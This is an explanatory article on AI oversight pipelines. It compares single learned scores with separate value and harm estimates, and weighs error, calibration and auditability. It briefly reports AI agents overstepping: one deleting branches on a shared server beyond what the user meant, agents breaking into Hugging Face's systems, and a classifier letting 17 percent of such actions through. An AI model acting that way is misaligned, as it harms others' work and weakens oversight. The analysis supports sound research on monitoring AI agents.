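# One learned score or separate estimates of value and risk: the trade-off for auditing AI oversight

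## The decision being scored and the two ways to score it

An AI agent is a language model that can act through software tools, for example by running commands, editing files or sending messages. An *oversight pipeline* is the chain of models, rules and people that decides whether to allow each action the agent proposes, block it, or escalate it to a human. In a chatbot, the pipeline makes the same decision about each draft answer.

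Pipelines reach that outcome in two main ways. Some act on a *composite score*, one number that a model has learned to produce directly from past decisions or preferences. Others make *separate estimates* of the action's benefit and expected harm, and report each one before combining them with a stated formula. A composite score avoids adding up the errors of several estimates, while separate estimates give an outside auditor a harm figure to test.

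Such pipelines already replace much human approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the one used with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a walled-off part of the machine, and needed no review. A second AI agent reviewed the other 720 and denied 7. Codex then found a safer route in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

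Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a similar arrangement, which became the default on several of its plans in August 2026. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reading files and editing inside the project folder skip review. For most other actions, a classifier quickly decides whether to block, and reasons at more length only about the actions this first check flags. Claude Code turns to the human after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. In one incident behind the design, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" and it started deleting branches on the shared server, which might have held other people's work.

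### Value, harm and the weight between them

To weigh an action like that deletion, a pipeline has to consider both its benefit and its possible harm. The *value estimate*, V, is the predicted benefit. The *harm estimate*, H, also called *risk*, is the predicted expected harm, which is the probability of harm times its severity. The EU AI Act's legal definition of risk, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, also combines probability with severity but does not prescribe multiplying them.

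A *combination rule* turns the estimates into a decision. A simple one allows the action if V − λH is above zero. Here λ (lambda) is the *trade-off weight*, the number of units of value that one unit of expected harm cancels.

Suppose a coding agent proposes two actions, with benefit and harm both measured in hours of developers' work (the numbers are invented). Action A restructures a live database. It would save 20 hours but has a 2 percent chance of causing an outage that would take up 800 hours. Action B installs a software package from outside the company. It would save 5 hours, but there is a 0.1 percent chance that the package is malicious and would take 1,000 hours to clean up.

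| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Value, V | 20 | 5 |
| Probability of harm | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Severity | 800 | 1,000 |
| Expected harm, H | 16 | 1 |
| V − λH with λ = 1 | +4 | +4 |
| V − λH with λ = 2 | −12 | +3 |

With λ at 1, both actions score +4, so the pipeline treats them alike and an auditor who sees only the score cannot tell them apart. But the decision to allow action A is more sensitive to an error in the estimated probability. If the true chance of an outage is 3 percent, A's score should be −4 and the pipeline should have blocked it. Action B should pass even if its estimated probability is four times too low. The tie also depends on λ. An organisation that counts an hour of harm as heavily as two hours of benefit would block A and allow B.

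λ expresses how much somebody is prepared to put at risk for a given gain, so measurement alone can't determine it. There are arguments for weighting harms more heavily than benefits of the same size. *AI in Public Decision‐Making* (De Fine Licht and Folland, 2025) includes this asymmetry among the principles of its framework for public administrators.

Other combination rules set a hard limit on harm and leave out V. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a guardrail that estimates the probability that an action will lead to harm and rejects the action if that probability is above a threshold. A more formal version, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), withholds an output if it would raise the log-odds of harm, compared with abstaining, by a set amount or more. A simple 1 percent limit on the probability of harm would reject action A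 and allow B, even though B has the worse worst case. Another option is to multiply the components. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark for scientific misuse, multiplies the severity of a request (1 to 5) by a factor for how usable and how new the dangerous content is, and then by 0 if the model refuses or 1 if it doesn't, so a refusal scores zero regardless of severity.

### What each design learns from and what it logs

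Developers train a composite score on verdicts, such as "allow" and "block", or on preferences, in which a person picks the better of two answers. Much of the research concerns two kinds of scoring model. Developers train a *reward model* to score answers, then use the scores to train another model or to select among its outputs. A *judge model* is a language model instructed to grade answers, often against a list of criteria.

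*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) describes the standard reward model, which gives each answer a single score and learns from comparisons that cover both helpfulness and harmlessness. Training minimises −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where r⁺ is the score of the preferred answer, r⁻ is the score of the rejected one, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Because this loss depends only on the difference between the scores, adding ten to every score doesn't change it. The scores therefore have no natural zero, and anyone using the model in a pipeline has to find a cut-off by other means.

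Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, built a composite design for agents' actions. They ran agents on nine real workplace applications, had two language models label each step EXECUTE, ASK or REFUSE, and settled the disagreements themselves. The resulting guard model outputs its reasoning, then a single decision token, then a short reason. Its log can hold the action, the probabilities of the three verdicts, the threshold and the text, but no probability of harm. A 0.3 on REFUSE is the probability the model assigns to that verdict. The verdicts it learned from reflect more than danger, because some tasks came with the profile of a cautious user and others with the profile of a permissive user, so the same action could carry different labels.

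Operators of this guard can send more actions to a human by raising a threshold, which sets how strongly the model must favour EXECUTE over ASK before an action runs. This threshold is not λ, and any weighing of harm against benefit in the labels stays inside the network.

Chen and colleagues chose three labels because a plain safe/unsafe label merges two questions, whether an action is harmful in itself and whether it suits the user's context. The guardrail in *OSGuard* (2026), built for agents that operate a computer, also has three verdicts: allowed, unrelated to the task, and unsafe. Finer verdicts help, but a number attached to a verdict can still mean several things. *Making Sense of AI Risk Scores*, by Cen, Siderius and colleagues, gives the example of a 20 percent chance of rain, which might mean that it rains on 20 of 100 such days, that it rains over a fifth of the city, or that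 rain of a particular heaviness is certain.

*SafetyAnalyst* (Li, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) instead estimates harms and benefits separately, for requests to a chatbot. One model lists the harms that could follow if the chatbot complied, and another lists the benefits. The models also give each effect's likelihood and extent, and note whether it is immediate. A formula with 28 weights then combines the effects into a total. The two models were trained on harms and benefits that larger models had written for about 19,000 requests. Li and colleagues fitted the weights separately, using 500 requests labelled harmful or benign. A log of this system can include the two lists, the weights and the total, so anyone with the log can redo the sum.

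The fitted weights are published so that readers can dispute them. A benefit counts only 7.59 percent as much as a harm, which corresponds very roughly to a λ of 13. At that value, the simple rule would block both action A and action B. But unlikely harms get almost no weight, so a severe but improbable harm like action B's would add almost nothing to the sum.

Many systems with separate scores measure something less than H. *Safe RLHF* (2023) trains a reward model on judgments of helpfulness and a *cost model*, which scores harmfulness, on judgments of harmlessness. Its successor, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), provides both single preferences and separate labels for the same questions and answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) trains a helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers and a safety model on 106,000 prompts with answers marked "safe" or "unsafe". These safety labels don't grade severity, so they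 don't teach the model to score a catastrophic answer as worse than a mildly improper one, and the separate score an auditor gets is not a probability times a severity.

### Designs in between

Codex mixes the two approaches. One reviewer agent handles each request, but OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* gives a rule with two inputs, the level of risk and the user's authorization. The policy denies critical-risk actions, allows high-risk ones only with enough authorization and no matching prohibition, and allows low- and medium-risk ones when policy permits. Authorization partly stands in for V, since a user who asked for an action presumably wants it. The app can show both assessments beside each reviewed request, and, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, Codex keeps transcripts of the reviews by default. An early version was closer to a composite score. In the code change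 *Add guardian approval MVP*, the reviewer approves automatically only when a single "risk_score" is below 80.

In reward modelling, the usual compromise is to put several scoring outputs, or heads, on one shared network. In *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) fit five heads, for accuracy, compliance, clarity, coverage and fidelity, and average them with equal weight to get the reward. They object to single scores because a fluent but inaccurate answer can get the same score as a correct but incomplete one. None of their heads measures harm, but a value head and a harm head could share a network in the same way. The heads would still share a lot, however, since all five in *Multi-Head ProbeRM* read one internal representation, which came from training the network as an ordinary single-score reward model on 95,017 comparisons. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling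 Are Complementary* (2025) puts a head for overall preference and heads for particular attributes on one network.

Training can also set the weights. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) describes ArmoRM, a reward model in which the network that scores the attributes stays frozen while a gating network learns from preferences how much to weight each attribute. Wang and colleagues note that the gate depends on the prompt. In a pipeline built like this, λ would vary from one request to the next, and an auditor would have to examine a learned function instead of the simple rule's single number.

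The pipeline closest to the composite score has separate value and harm parts but trains both only through the final decision. In the running example, with λ at 1, adding 15 to both action B's value and its harm gives action A's pair of numbers and leaves the score at +4. Training on final decisions alone gives no reason to prefer one pair to the other, so the log would contain a "harm" figure that no harm label had constrained.

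### What an auditor may want to check

*Auditability* is how far someone outside the team that built the pipeline can check a claim about it against evidence. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes it from transparency (information about the system is available) and explainability (people can understand how the system works). According to the paper, an auditor who has documentation, traceable data and logs may be able to assess a system that is neither transparent nor explainable.

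An auditor can check claims about the decisions themselves under either design, using a set of actions, the pipeline's verdicts and a trusted view of what those verdicts should have been. Anthropic ran its classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped, and the classifier let 17 percent through. The verdicts alone were enough to calculate that rate, but not to show that in most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger and misjudged whether the user had consented.

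To check a claim about the harm predictions, for instance that actions like A go wrong about 2% of the time, an auditor needs the logged probabilities and a record of what happened afterwards. The auditor can then test calibration, which is how closely the predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies. To check a claim about the weight given to harm, the auditor needs λ or enough verdicts to infer it.

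A company can also produce separate ratings after the event. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a model re-graded flagged sessions on two scales from 0 to 10, one for the severity of harm and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. These ratings are useful evidence about outcomes, but they don't show what the classifier computed when it allowed an action.

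All of this assumes that the auditor gets the records. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define such audits as third-party verification of developers' claims with deep access to non-public information. They acknowledge that at the lower of their four levels of assurance, auditors rely more on what the company provides. In practice, outside investigators can have less access than this definition requires. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that after OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the only outside investigation consisted of three researchers working for six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved. In Goyal and colleagues' own experiments, more queries and more computing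 power improved estimates of how differently a model treats two groups the most, whereas access to the model's internals was decisive for detecting when a developer had swapped in a false response.

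## The case for training one score

A separate harm figure helps an auditor, but producing one can make the pipeline's decisions worse. Every estimate contains some error, and the combination rule carries those errors into the final score. Supporters of the composite score argue that because the pipeline acts on only one number, developers should train one model to get that number right.

### How the errors add up

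Take action A, the database restructuring, and suppose its true value is 20 hours and its true expected harm 16, so that its true score with λ at 1 is +4. Suppose also that the pipeline's estimate of the probability has a typical error (a standard deviation) of 30 percent, that its estimate of severity has one of 40 percent, and that the two errors are independent. Ku (1966), in *Notes on the Use of Propagation of Error Formulas*, gives the variance of a product of two independent quantities. In relative terms, the typical error of the product is

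√(0.3² + 0.4² + 0.3² × 0.4²) ≈ 0.51

H is therefore off by about 51 percent, or 8.2 hours. Adding an independent error of 2 hours in V raises the total error only to √(8.2² + 2²), or about 8.5 hours. But action A passes by just 4 hours. If the errors are normally distributed, the score has the wrong sign about 32 percent of the time, and the pipeline then blocks an action it should allow.

The 32 percent figure is approximate. Ku assumed when checking the normal approximation that each quantity is at least ten times its standard deviation, but here the ratios are about 3.3 and 2.5. Multiplying two such uncertain estimates produces a skewed distribution with occasional large overestimates. Correcting for the skew lowers the figure to about 29 percent.

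Action B has the same margin of 4 hours but an expected harm of 1 hour. With the same percentage errors in probability and severity, and the same 2-hour error in V, its total error is about 2.1 hours and its score has the wrong sign about 3 percent of the time. *PolyStepOR* (2026), a paper on training models to make decisions, notes that large errors may leave a decision unchanged while small errors near a decision boundary can lead to a bad one. Compounded errors in probability and severity are most likely to give the score the wrong sign when the expected harm is large and the margin is narrow.

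For the simple rule with any λ, the variance of the score is

Var(V − λH) = Var(V) + λ²Var(H) − 2λCov(V, H)

Because of the middle term, an organisation that doubles λ also doubles the contribution of harm errors to the score, from 8.2 hours to 16.5 for action A. The last term, which contains the covariance of the two errors, can reduce the score's error. If the pipeline overestimates how many services use the database, it will probably overestimate both the hours saved and the harm from an outage, and the two errors partly cancel in the subtraction. They cancel completely only if they are perfectly correlated and the typical error in V is λ times the typical error in H.

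For action A, the error in V is too small to cancel much of the error in H. Even if the two errors were perfectly correlated, the total would only fall from 8.5 hours to 6.2. But if V were also off by 8.2 hours, a correlation of 0.9 would cut the total from 11.6 hours to 3.7, and wrong decisions from about 37 percent to 14 percent. A model trained directly on the difference between V and H can get this benefit without estimating either one, whereas two separately trained models may share fewer errors. Within the harm estimate, shared errors make the result worse. If one mistake inflates both probability and severity, the 30 and 40 percent errors add up to roughly 70 percent.

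Running the harm model several times and averaging the results can reduce the error, but only to a limited extent, because repeated answers from one model tend to repeat its mistakes. Averaging ten independent estimates would reduce the error from 8.2 hours to 2.6. If the estimates have a correlation of 0.5, Ku's formula for averages gives 6.1 hours instead. Averaging does not reduce systematic error, which is the same in every estimate.

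However, this arithmetic covers only the design with separate estimates. A composite score also has an error, and it decides action A more reliably only if that error is below 8.5 hours. A network that outputs one number still has to account for how likely and how bad an outage is, and it can misjudge both. Developers can also avoid the multiplication and still keep the harm figure by training one model to predict expected harm directly. If that model were off by 30 percent, the total error would be 5.2 hours and the pipeline would get action A wrong about 22 percent of the time.

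### Accurate estimates that still mislead

A stronger argument for the composite score doesn't depend on estimation error. Suppose that half of the databases on which agents propose action A have many connected services, and half have none. Restructuring a connected database is more likely to cause an outage, and the outage is more severe. The pipeline's models can't distinguish the two kinds of database, but they perfectly predict the average probability and severity of an outage.

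| | Connected | Unconnected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of an outage | 0.04 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Severity of an outage, in hours | 1,400 | 200 | 800 |
| Expected harm | 56 | 0 | 28 |

The pipeline multiplies 0.02 by 800, gets an expected harm of 16 hours and allows the action with a score of +4. The true expected harm is 28 hours, so the right score is −8. The 12-hour difference is the covariance between probability and severity, which neither average contains. More data of the same kind would not help, because both models are already as good as they can be.

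*The Perils of Learning Before Optimizing* (Cameron, Hartford and colleagues, 2021) analyses this problem in general by comparing two approaches. In two-stage learning, developers train models to predict each unknown quantity, then choose the best decision given the predictions. In end-to-end learning, they train the predictor on the quality of the decisions it leads to. The paper proves that when the decision rule multiplies two predictions, two-stage learning can do worse by an arbitrarily large factor, even if each approach has the best possible predictor for its own training objective. This result therefore doesn't depend on the usual explanation for the advantage of end-to-end learning, which is that all models make errors and end-to-end models make less harmful ones.

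Their proof uses a repeated choice between two options, where each option's penalty is the product of two numbers. In a version with small numbers, the first option always pairs a 10 with a 0, in random order, so its penalty is zero. The second pairs 4.9 with 4.9, for a penalty of about 24. A two-stage system estimates only the average of each number. Both numbers in the first option average 5, so the system calculates a penalty of 25 and picks the second option every time. An end-to-end system picks the first and incurs only a fixed penalty that both systems share, so the ratio of their total penalties grows without limit as the number of choices rises. Cameron and colleagues also proved that for any non-linear way of combining two predictions, there is a problem on which a two-stage system does worse.

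Whether the gap matters in practice depends on the direction of the error. In a simulation, Cameron and colleagues had a delivery company choose one of 20 possible depot sites to serve 20 customers, where a hidden factor such as bad weather could affect both demand and travel times. End-to-end learning matched the best achievable result at all eleven levels of correlation. Two-stage learning matched it when demand and travel time were independent, but fell further short as the positive correlation grew. When the correlation was negative, two-stage learning overestimated the costs but still tended to choose the right site. The same would happen with action A if the riskier databases had the less severe outages. Swapping the two severities in the table gives a true expected harm of 4 hours. The pipeline's estimate of 16 hours would be four times the true value, but allowing the action would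 still be correct.

The size of the loss in real systems is unknown. Cameron and colleagues found published work on bus routes, ride-sharing, supply chains and deliveries that multiplied predictions in this way, but could not get the raw data for any of it.

### Where the loss comes from

Cameron and colleagues also proved that the two-stage approach loses nothing if the rule either combines the predictions linearly or multiplies two quantities that are independent given the information the models have.

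Because V − λH is linear in V and H when λ is fixed, the score is right on average if both estimates are right on average for the cases that the pipeline can't tell apart, however strongly value and harm are correlated. In the database example, an accurate estimate of H would be 28, the score would be −8, and an auditor could still examine the 28. The pipeline goes wrong because it splits harm into probability and severity and multiplies their averages. Separating value from expected harm doesn't make the score less accurate here, so the result is an argument only against computing H that way, and developers can accept it and still report H separately.

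They can even keep probability and severity separate if they define severity as the average cost of the outages that actually happen. In the example, every outage happens on a connected database, so this severity is 1,400, and 0.02 × 1,400 gives the correct 28. But developers then have to train the severity model on incidents alone, which may be few. They could also give both models data on whether a database is connected, which would make probability and severity independent given that information. Cameron and colleagues discuss the same remedy for weather and deliveries, but warn that sources of correlation are abundant and hard to discover.

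End-to-end training need not produce meaningful components, just as training value and harm parts only on the final decision need not. Cameron and colleagues prove that end-to-end training reaches the best decision by having the model output the expected product in place of the first quantity and 1 in place of the second. For action A, the log would then show a "probability" of 28 and a "severity" of 1.

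The linear rule also has to reflect what the organisation cares about. Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, explains that an accurate estimate of the average of the unknown quantities is enough for the best decision when the objective is linear in them, but not when it is non-linear. For example, an organisation might consider one outage of 1,000 hours much worse than ten of 100 hours, and an average of hours would miss the difference. It could keep the linear rule by giving the hours of large outages more weight before averaging, so that H measures harm as the organisation sees it.

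### Verdicts are easier to collect

The remaining arguments for a composite score are practical, and the most important is that its training data is easier to collect. To estimate a probability like action B's 0.1 percent to within about 30 percent, developers need around ten incidents, which means watching some 10,000 similar actions. A reviewer could give a verdict on each of those actions without waiting for an incident.

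Reward modelling has a similar shortage. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* reports that preferences are plentiful, while ratings of each attribute of an answer are expensive when people write them and often poor when language models do. HelpSteer2, a high-quality set of human ratings, has only 20,000 samples. The researchers compared versions of one small model on RewardBench, a test of how well reward models pick the better answer. A single-score version trained on 40,000 preferences averaged 64.2, while a version trained on HelpSteer2's attribute ratings averaged 55.8. The gap widened to 68.2 against 50.6 when the first was trained on 400,000 preferences and the second on 240,000 machine-rated answers. Adding weak attribute scores can also make a good single score less reliable. In one experiment, combining the two kinds of model to pick the best of several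 answers worked worse than using an ordinary single-score model.

But in the same experiments, both kinds of head improved when the researchers trained them together on the 40,000 preferences and HelpSteer2. The average of the attribute scores rose from 55.8 to 65.4, and the single score rose from 64.2 to 71.0. On the safety questions, they rose from 57.4 to 75.8 and from 66.2 to 81.1, respectively. Developers can therefore use plentiful preferences to make up for scarce ratings, and the ratings also improve the single score. However, the attribute heads predict qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, so the results don't show that the method would produce a good estimate of expected harm.

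Developers can also have models write the component labels. Wang and colleagues label the data for the five heads of *Multi-Head ProbeRM* with two teacher models and a rubric (a list of scoring criteria) derived from preferences. This removes much of the labelling cost, but the heads may learn the teachers' mistakes.

Overall verdicts may be cheap to collect partly because they are less reliable. In *Safe RLHF*, crowdworkers who judged helpfulness and safety separately agreed 69.0 percent of the time on helpfulness and 66.5 percent on safety. When they gave one overall preference, agreement fell to 61.7 percent. In spot checks, the researchers approved at least 90 percent of the separate labels but less than 80 percent of the overall ones. Someone choosing between a helpful but risky answer and a safe but useless one must weigh the two qualities as well as judge them, and people weigh them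 differently. *PKU-SafeRLHF* reports that models trained with separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness did significantly better on both than models trained with single preferences.

Separate harm labels can also be unreliable. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two sets of human feedback and found that annotators' inconsistencies leaned systematically in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's harm classification for 18.6 percent of prompts. An organisation that pays for separate labels still has to check whether they measure anything stable.

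### No weights to tune

With a composite score, nobody has to set λ by hand. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Rubrics as Rewards* that hand-set weights can be hard to get right, and that a judge model's single overall score worked better than a fixed weighted sum. *Safe RLHF* tested seven fixed weights on harm, from 0.01 to 100, when training a chatbot. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as a method that changes the weight during training.

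But training on verdicts doesn't remove λ. If reviewers who use the simple rule block action A and allow action B, their λ must be between 1.25 and 5, because A's value is 1.25 times its expected harm and B's is 5 times. When reviewers disagree, the model learns a mixture of their weightings that nobody chose.

Developers who want to avoid hand-tuning can keep the components and fit only the weights, as SafetyAnalyst's developers did with a few hundred labels. *Safe RLHF*'s own method adjusts λ automatically to keep average harm within a limit, lowering λ while the chatbot stays within it. People still have to choose the limit, but it may be easier to discuss than an exchange rate between helpfulness and harm. Sometimes the exact weights hardly matter. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the labels that marked some criteria as more important than others, the trained model scored 38.8 percent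 on a medical benchmark, compared with 37.2 percent with the labels. But λ can matter much more, as it does for action A.

### Training on the decision itself

The last argument is that training a model to predict value and harm optimises for accuracy that the pipeline doesn't need. Liu illustrates this with a choice between two routes. One always costs 1, and the cost of the other depends on conditions, summarised by a number x. The true costs follow a curve, but the developers fit a straight line. This is a *misspecified model*, one whose form can't represent the true relationship however much data it gets. Drivers who follow the line that best fits the costs switch routes at x = 4. They should switch at about x = 1, and a line that fits the data less well puts the switch close to that point. Drivers who follow the more accurate model therefore take the wrong route whenever x is between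 about 1 and 4.

Decision-focused learning avoids this by training on decision loss, which measures how much worse the chosen decision is than the best one in hindsight. If action A's true score is +4, predictions of +1 and +400 both lead the pipeline to allow it, so the loss is zero. A prediction of −1 leads the pipeline to block it, so the loss is 4. Training therefore concentrates on getting the sign right, which is all the pipeline uses.

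Concentrating on the sign also discards much of the information about costs in the data, so Liu notes that training on decision loss may learn more slowly than ordinary prediction when the model can represent the true relationship. It is also harder computationally, because a small change in a prediction usually leaves the decision unchanged but occasionally flips it. Which kind of training leads to better decisions therefore depends partly on how badly misspecified the model is. Liu recommends collecting data where the decision is close, near x = 1 in the example. Developers who estimate value and harm separately can gain the same advantage by gathering most of their harm labels from actions whose scores are near zero.

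A composite score trained on verdicts learns to predict what reviewers decided, which doesn't necessarily minimise decision loss because reviewers can be wrong about an action's consequences. To calculate the decision loss for action A, developers need to know what the restructuring saved and what damage it did, and they can observe neither if the pipeline blocked it. *PolyStepOR* shows how to train without examples of the best decision, by trying out candidate decisions and evaluating them, but this still requires a way to determine the loss from each candidate. Developers who want to minimise decision loss therefore need evidence about value and harm, the expensive data they hoped to avoid by collecting verdicts.

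## The case for keeping value and harm apart

Collecting evidence about harm takes a lot of resources, but a pipeline that reports predicted harm (H) separately lets outsiders do things they can't do with a composite score. An auditor can check the harm predictions against what happened, and a policy-maker can change the weight given to harm or set a limit on it.

### Checking H against what happened

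Suppose a pipeline has approved 1,000 actions like action A, the database restructuring, and logged a probability of harm of 0.02 for each. If that estimate is right and the outages are independent, about 20 actions should cause an outage. The standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or 4.4, so an auditor should expect between about 11 and 29 outages. If the auditor finds 45, the count is 5.6 standard deviations above the expected number. If the estimate were accurate, fewer than one audit in a million would find that many. The true rate is probably near 4.5 percent. At that rate, each action has an expected harm of 36 hours and a score of −16, so the pipeline should have blocked all of them.

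Someone auditing a composite score could count the same 45 outages, but a score of +4 doesn't imply any particular number of them. The developers could reply that they had expected 45 and thought the benefits were worth it. A logged probability rules out that reply because it commits the developers to a figure before anyone knows the outcome.

The auditor should add up the damage as well as count the incidents. In the earlier example of connected and unconnected databases, the pipeline predicted the average probability and severity perfectly but got their product wrong, because outages happened only where they did 1,400 hours of damage. Counting incidents would turn up the expected 20 or so outages and not reveal the problem. The total damage would come to about 28,000 hours, whereas an H of 16 predicts 16,000. If each outage did 800 hours of damage, that gap would be about 3.4 standard deviations.

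This kind of check is much weaker for rare harms. At action B's probability of 0.001, 1,000 approvals should produce one incident. If the true probability is three times higher, the auditor will see about three, but an accurate estimate would also produce three or more about 8 percent of the time. With 10,000 approvals, the difference between 10 incidents and 30 is clear enough, but nobody would want to wait that long if the harm were catastrophic. Blocked actions have no outcomes, so the auditor also can't tell from the incident record whether the pipeline overestimates the harm of what it blocks.

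### Changing the weight or capping the harm

An organisation that decides to count harm twice as heavily only has to change λ from 1 to 2. The pipeline then blocks action A and still allows action B, and no model needs retraining. Before making the change, the organisation can recompute the scores of last month's actions to see which decisions would have been different.

| Rule | Action A (V = 20, H = 16) | Action B (V = 5, H = 1) |
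|---|---|---|
| V − H above 0 | +4, allow | +4, allow |
| V − 2H above 0 | −12, block | +3, allow |
| H at most 10 | block | allow |
| Composite score, cut-off raised above 4 | block | block |

The last row shows what happens if a composite score has learned V − H and its operators want to be more cautious. They can raise the cut-off, but A and B have the same score, so any cut-off that blocks A also blocks B. To separate the two actions, the developers would have to collect verdicts from reviewers who apply the new weighting, then retrain the model.

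A regulator may prefer not to trade harm against value at all. If H must not exceed 10 hours, the pipeline blocks action A even if A would save 2,000 hours of work. Under V − λH, a large enough benefit always outweighs the harm.

However, such a limit applies to the estimate, which can be wrong. With the errors assumed earlier (30 percent in probability and 40 percent in severity), the pipeline would put action A's harm at 10 hours or less about a quarter of the time and let it through. Operators can guard against this by adding a margin for uncertainty to the estimate before comparing it with the limit. The limit also covers only one action at a time. Ten actions with an expected harm of 9 hours each would all pass, although their total is 90 hours. With H in the log, operators can also limit the total expected harm for a whole session.

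### From a limit on harm to a training method

In 2023, *Safe RLHF* built a limit of this kind into a chatbot's training. Crowdworkers first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm and labelled it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then compared pairs of answers to the same question, ranking them once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If the question was how to become a serial killer, a complete and well-organised answer would rank above a refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness. The crowdworkers agreed more often on these separate rankings than on a single overall preference, perhaps because they didn't have to decide whether helpfulness or harmlessness mattered more.

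The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings in the usual way. The cost model learned from the harmlessness rankings and also from the safe and unsafe labels. For a pair in which the first answer is the more harmful, its loss is

−log σ(c₁ − c₂) − log σ(s₁c₁) − log σ(s₂c₂)

where c is the cost score of an answer and s is +1 if crowdworkers labelled it harmful and −1 if they labelled it harmless. The first term is the standard comparison, which leaves the zero point arbitrary. The other two push harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below it. The cost model therefore has a meaningful zero, which a limit on harm needs.

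Training then maximises the chatbot's average reward, J_R, on condition that its average cost, J_C, stays at or below zero. The researchers add a constant to J_C to make the condition stricter or looser. They turn this into a single problem with a Lagrange multiplier, a standard device for optimising under a constraint:

maximise over chatbots, and minimise over λ ≥ 0, the quantity J_R − λJ_C

The algorithm alternates between updating the chatbot and updating λ, which is the same exchange rate as in the simple rule. While the average harm score is above the limit, λ rises and harm weighs more heavily in the next update. Once the chatbot is within the limit, λ falls again.

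After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers that Alpaca-7B, a small model, gave to the test questions fell from 53.08 percent to 2.45 percent. Human evaluators also found the final model more helpful. A chatbot trained on single overall preferences became more helpful too, but its harmlessness improved much less. Harmlessness also improved much less in a chatbot trained with an ordinary safety classifier in place of the cost model. This suggests that the rankings contain information about degrees of harm that safe/unsafe labels lack.

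The constraint has two weaknesses. It limits only the average cost, so nine answers with a cost of −2 can offset one with a cost of +18. A chatbot that stays within the limit during training may also exceed it on new questions.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) addresses the second weakness with a method called HC-RLHF. The method sets some prompts aside and trains on the rest under a deliberately pessimistic constraint, which requires the average cost plus a margin for uncertainty to stay within the limit. It then runs the trained model on the held-out prompts and calculates an upper confidence bound on its average cost. If the bound is above the limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

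The bound depends on the number of held-out prompts. In an invented example, the average cost on those prompts is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 10. With 4,000 prompts, the 90 percent upper bound is −0.5 + 1.28 × 10/√4,000, or about −0.3, which is below a limit of zero, so the model passes. With 100 prompts and the same average and standard deviation, the bound is about +0.8, and the model fails.

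Chittepu and colleagues prove that HC-RLHF returns an unsafe model no more often than a rate the developer chooses. They tested it 30 times with that rate set at 10 percent and saw no failures. This is reasonable support, because a method that failed 10 percent of the time would have only about a 4 percent chance of passing all 30 trials. They also compared it with Safe RLHF at five limits, with one trial each. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF broke the two strictest.

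But "unsafe" in this proof means that the cost model's average score is above the limit on prompts like those used in training. The guarantee no longer holds if users start asking different questions, and any faults in the cost model carry over to it. HC-RLHF also trains its cost model on comparisons alone, without the terms that use the safe and unsafe labels. This training doesn't tie a score of zero to the boundary between safe and unsafe answers, so an auditor would have to establish separately what the guaranteed limit means.

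### Adjusting the weight after training

Both of these methods fix the balance between helpfulness and harm in the chatbot's weights, so changing that balance requires more training. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) leave the chatbot unchanged and apply the balance when it answers. In the simplest version, the chatbot writes several answers to each request and the system picks the one with the highest r − λc, where r is the reward score, c is the cost score and λ is the weight given to the cost score.

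To find λ, they sample answers to a small set of prompts. The average cost falls as λ rises, so a binary search quickly finds the smallest λ that meets the limit. For one Llama model with 3 billion parameters, this was 0.6. In their tests, smaller values broke the limit, and larger ones made the answers less helpful than they needed to be. A policy-maker who wants a stricter limit only has to repeat the search, which will raise λ, as in the example of actions A and B, where it rose from 1 to 2.

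This flexibility comes with some loss of performance. Picking among several answers with the calibrated λ worked best among the methods that leave the model unchanged, but Safe RLHF, which retrains the model, gave the best combination of helpfulness and harmlessness. Like Safe RLHF, the method also limits only the average cost. Chittepu and colleagues point out that an average limit can miss rare but severe failures, and refer to a newer method that constrains the whole distribution of costs.

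They also asked GPT-4o-mini to rate answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. Its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separately trained reward and cost models that they used as a reference. Both of GPT-4o-mini's ratings seemed to measure the overall quality of an answer, and they barely changed when λ did. An organisation that asks one general-purpose judge for both estimates, instead of training separate models, may therefore get largely the same information from each.

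### A harm estimate with visible parts

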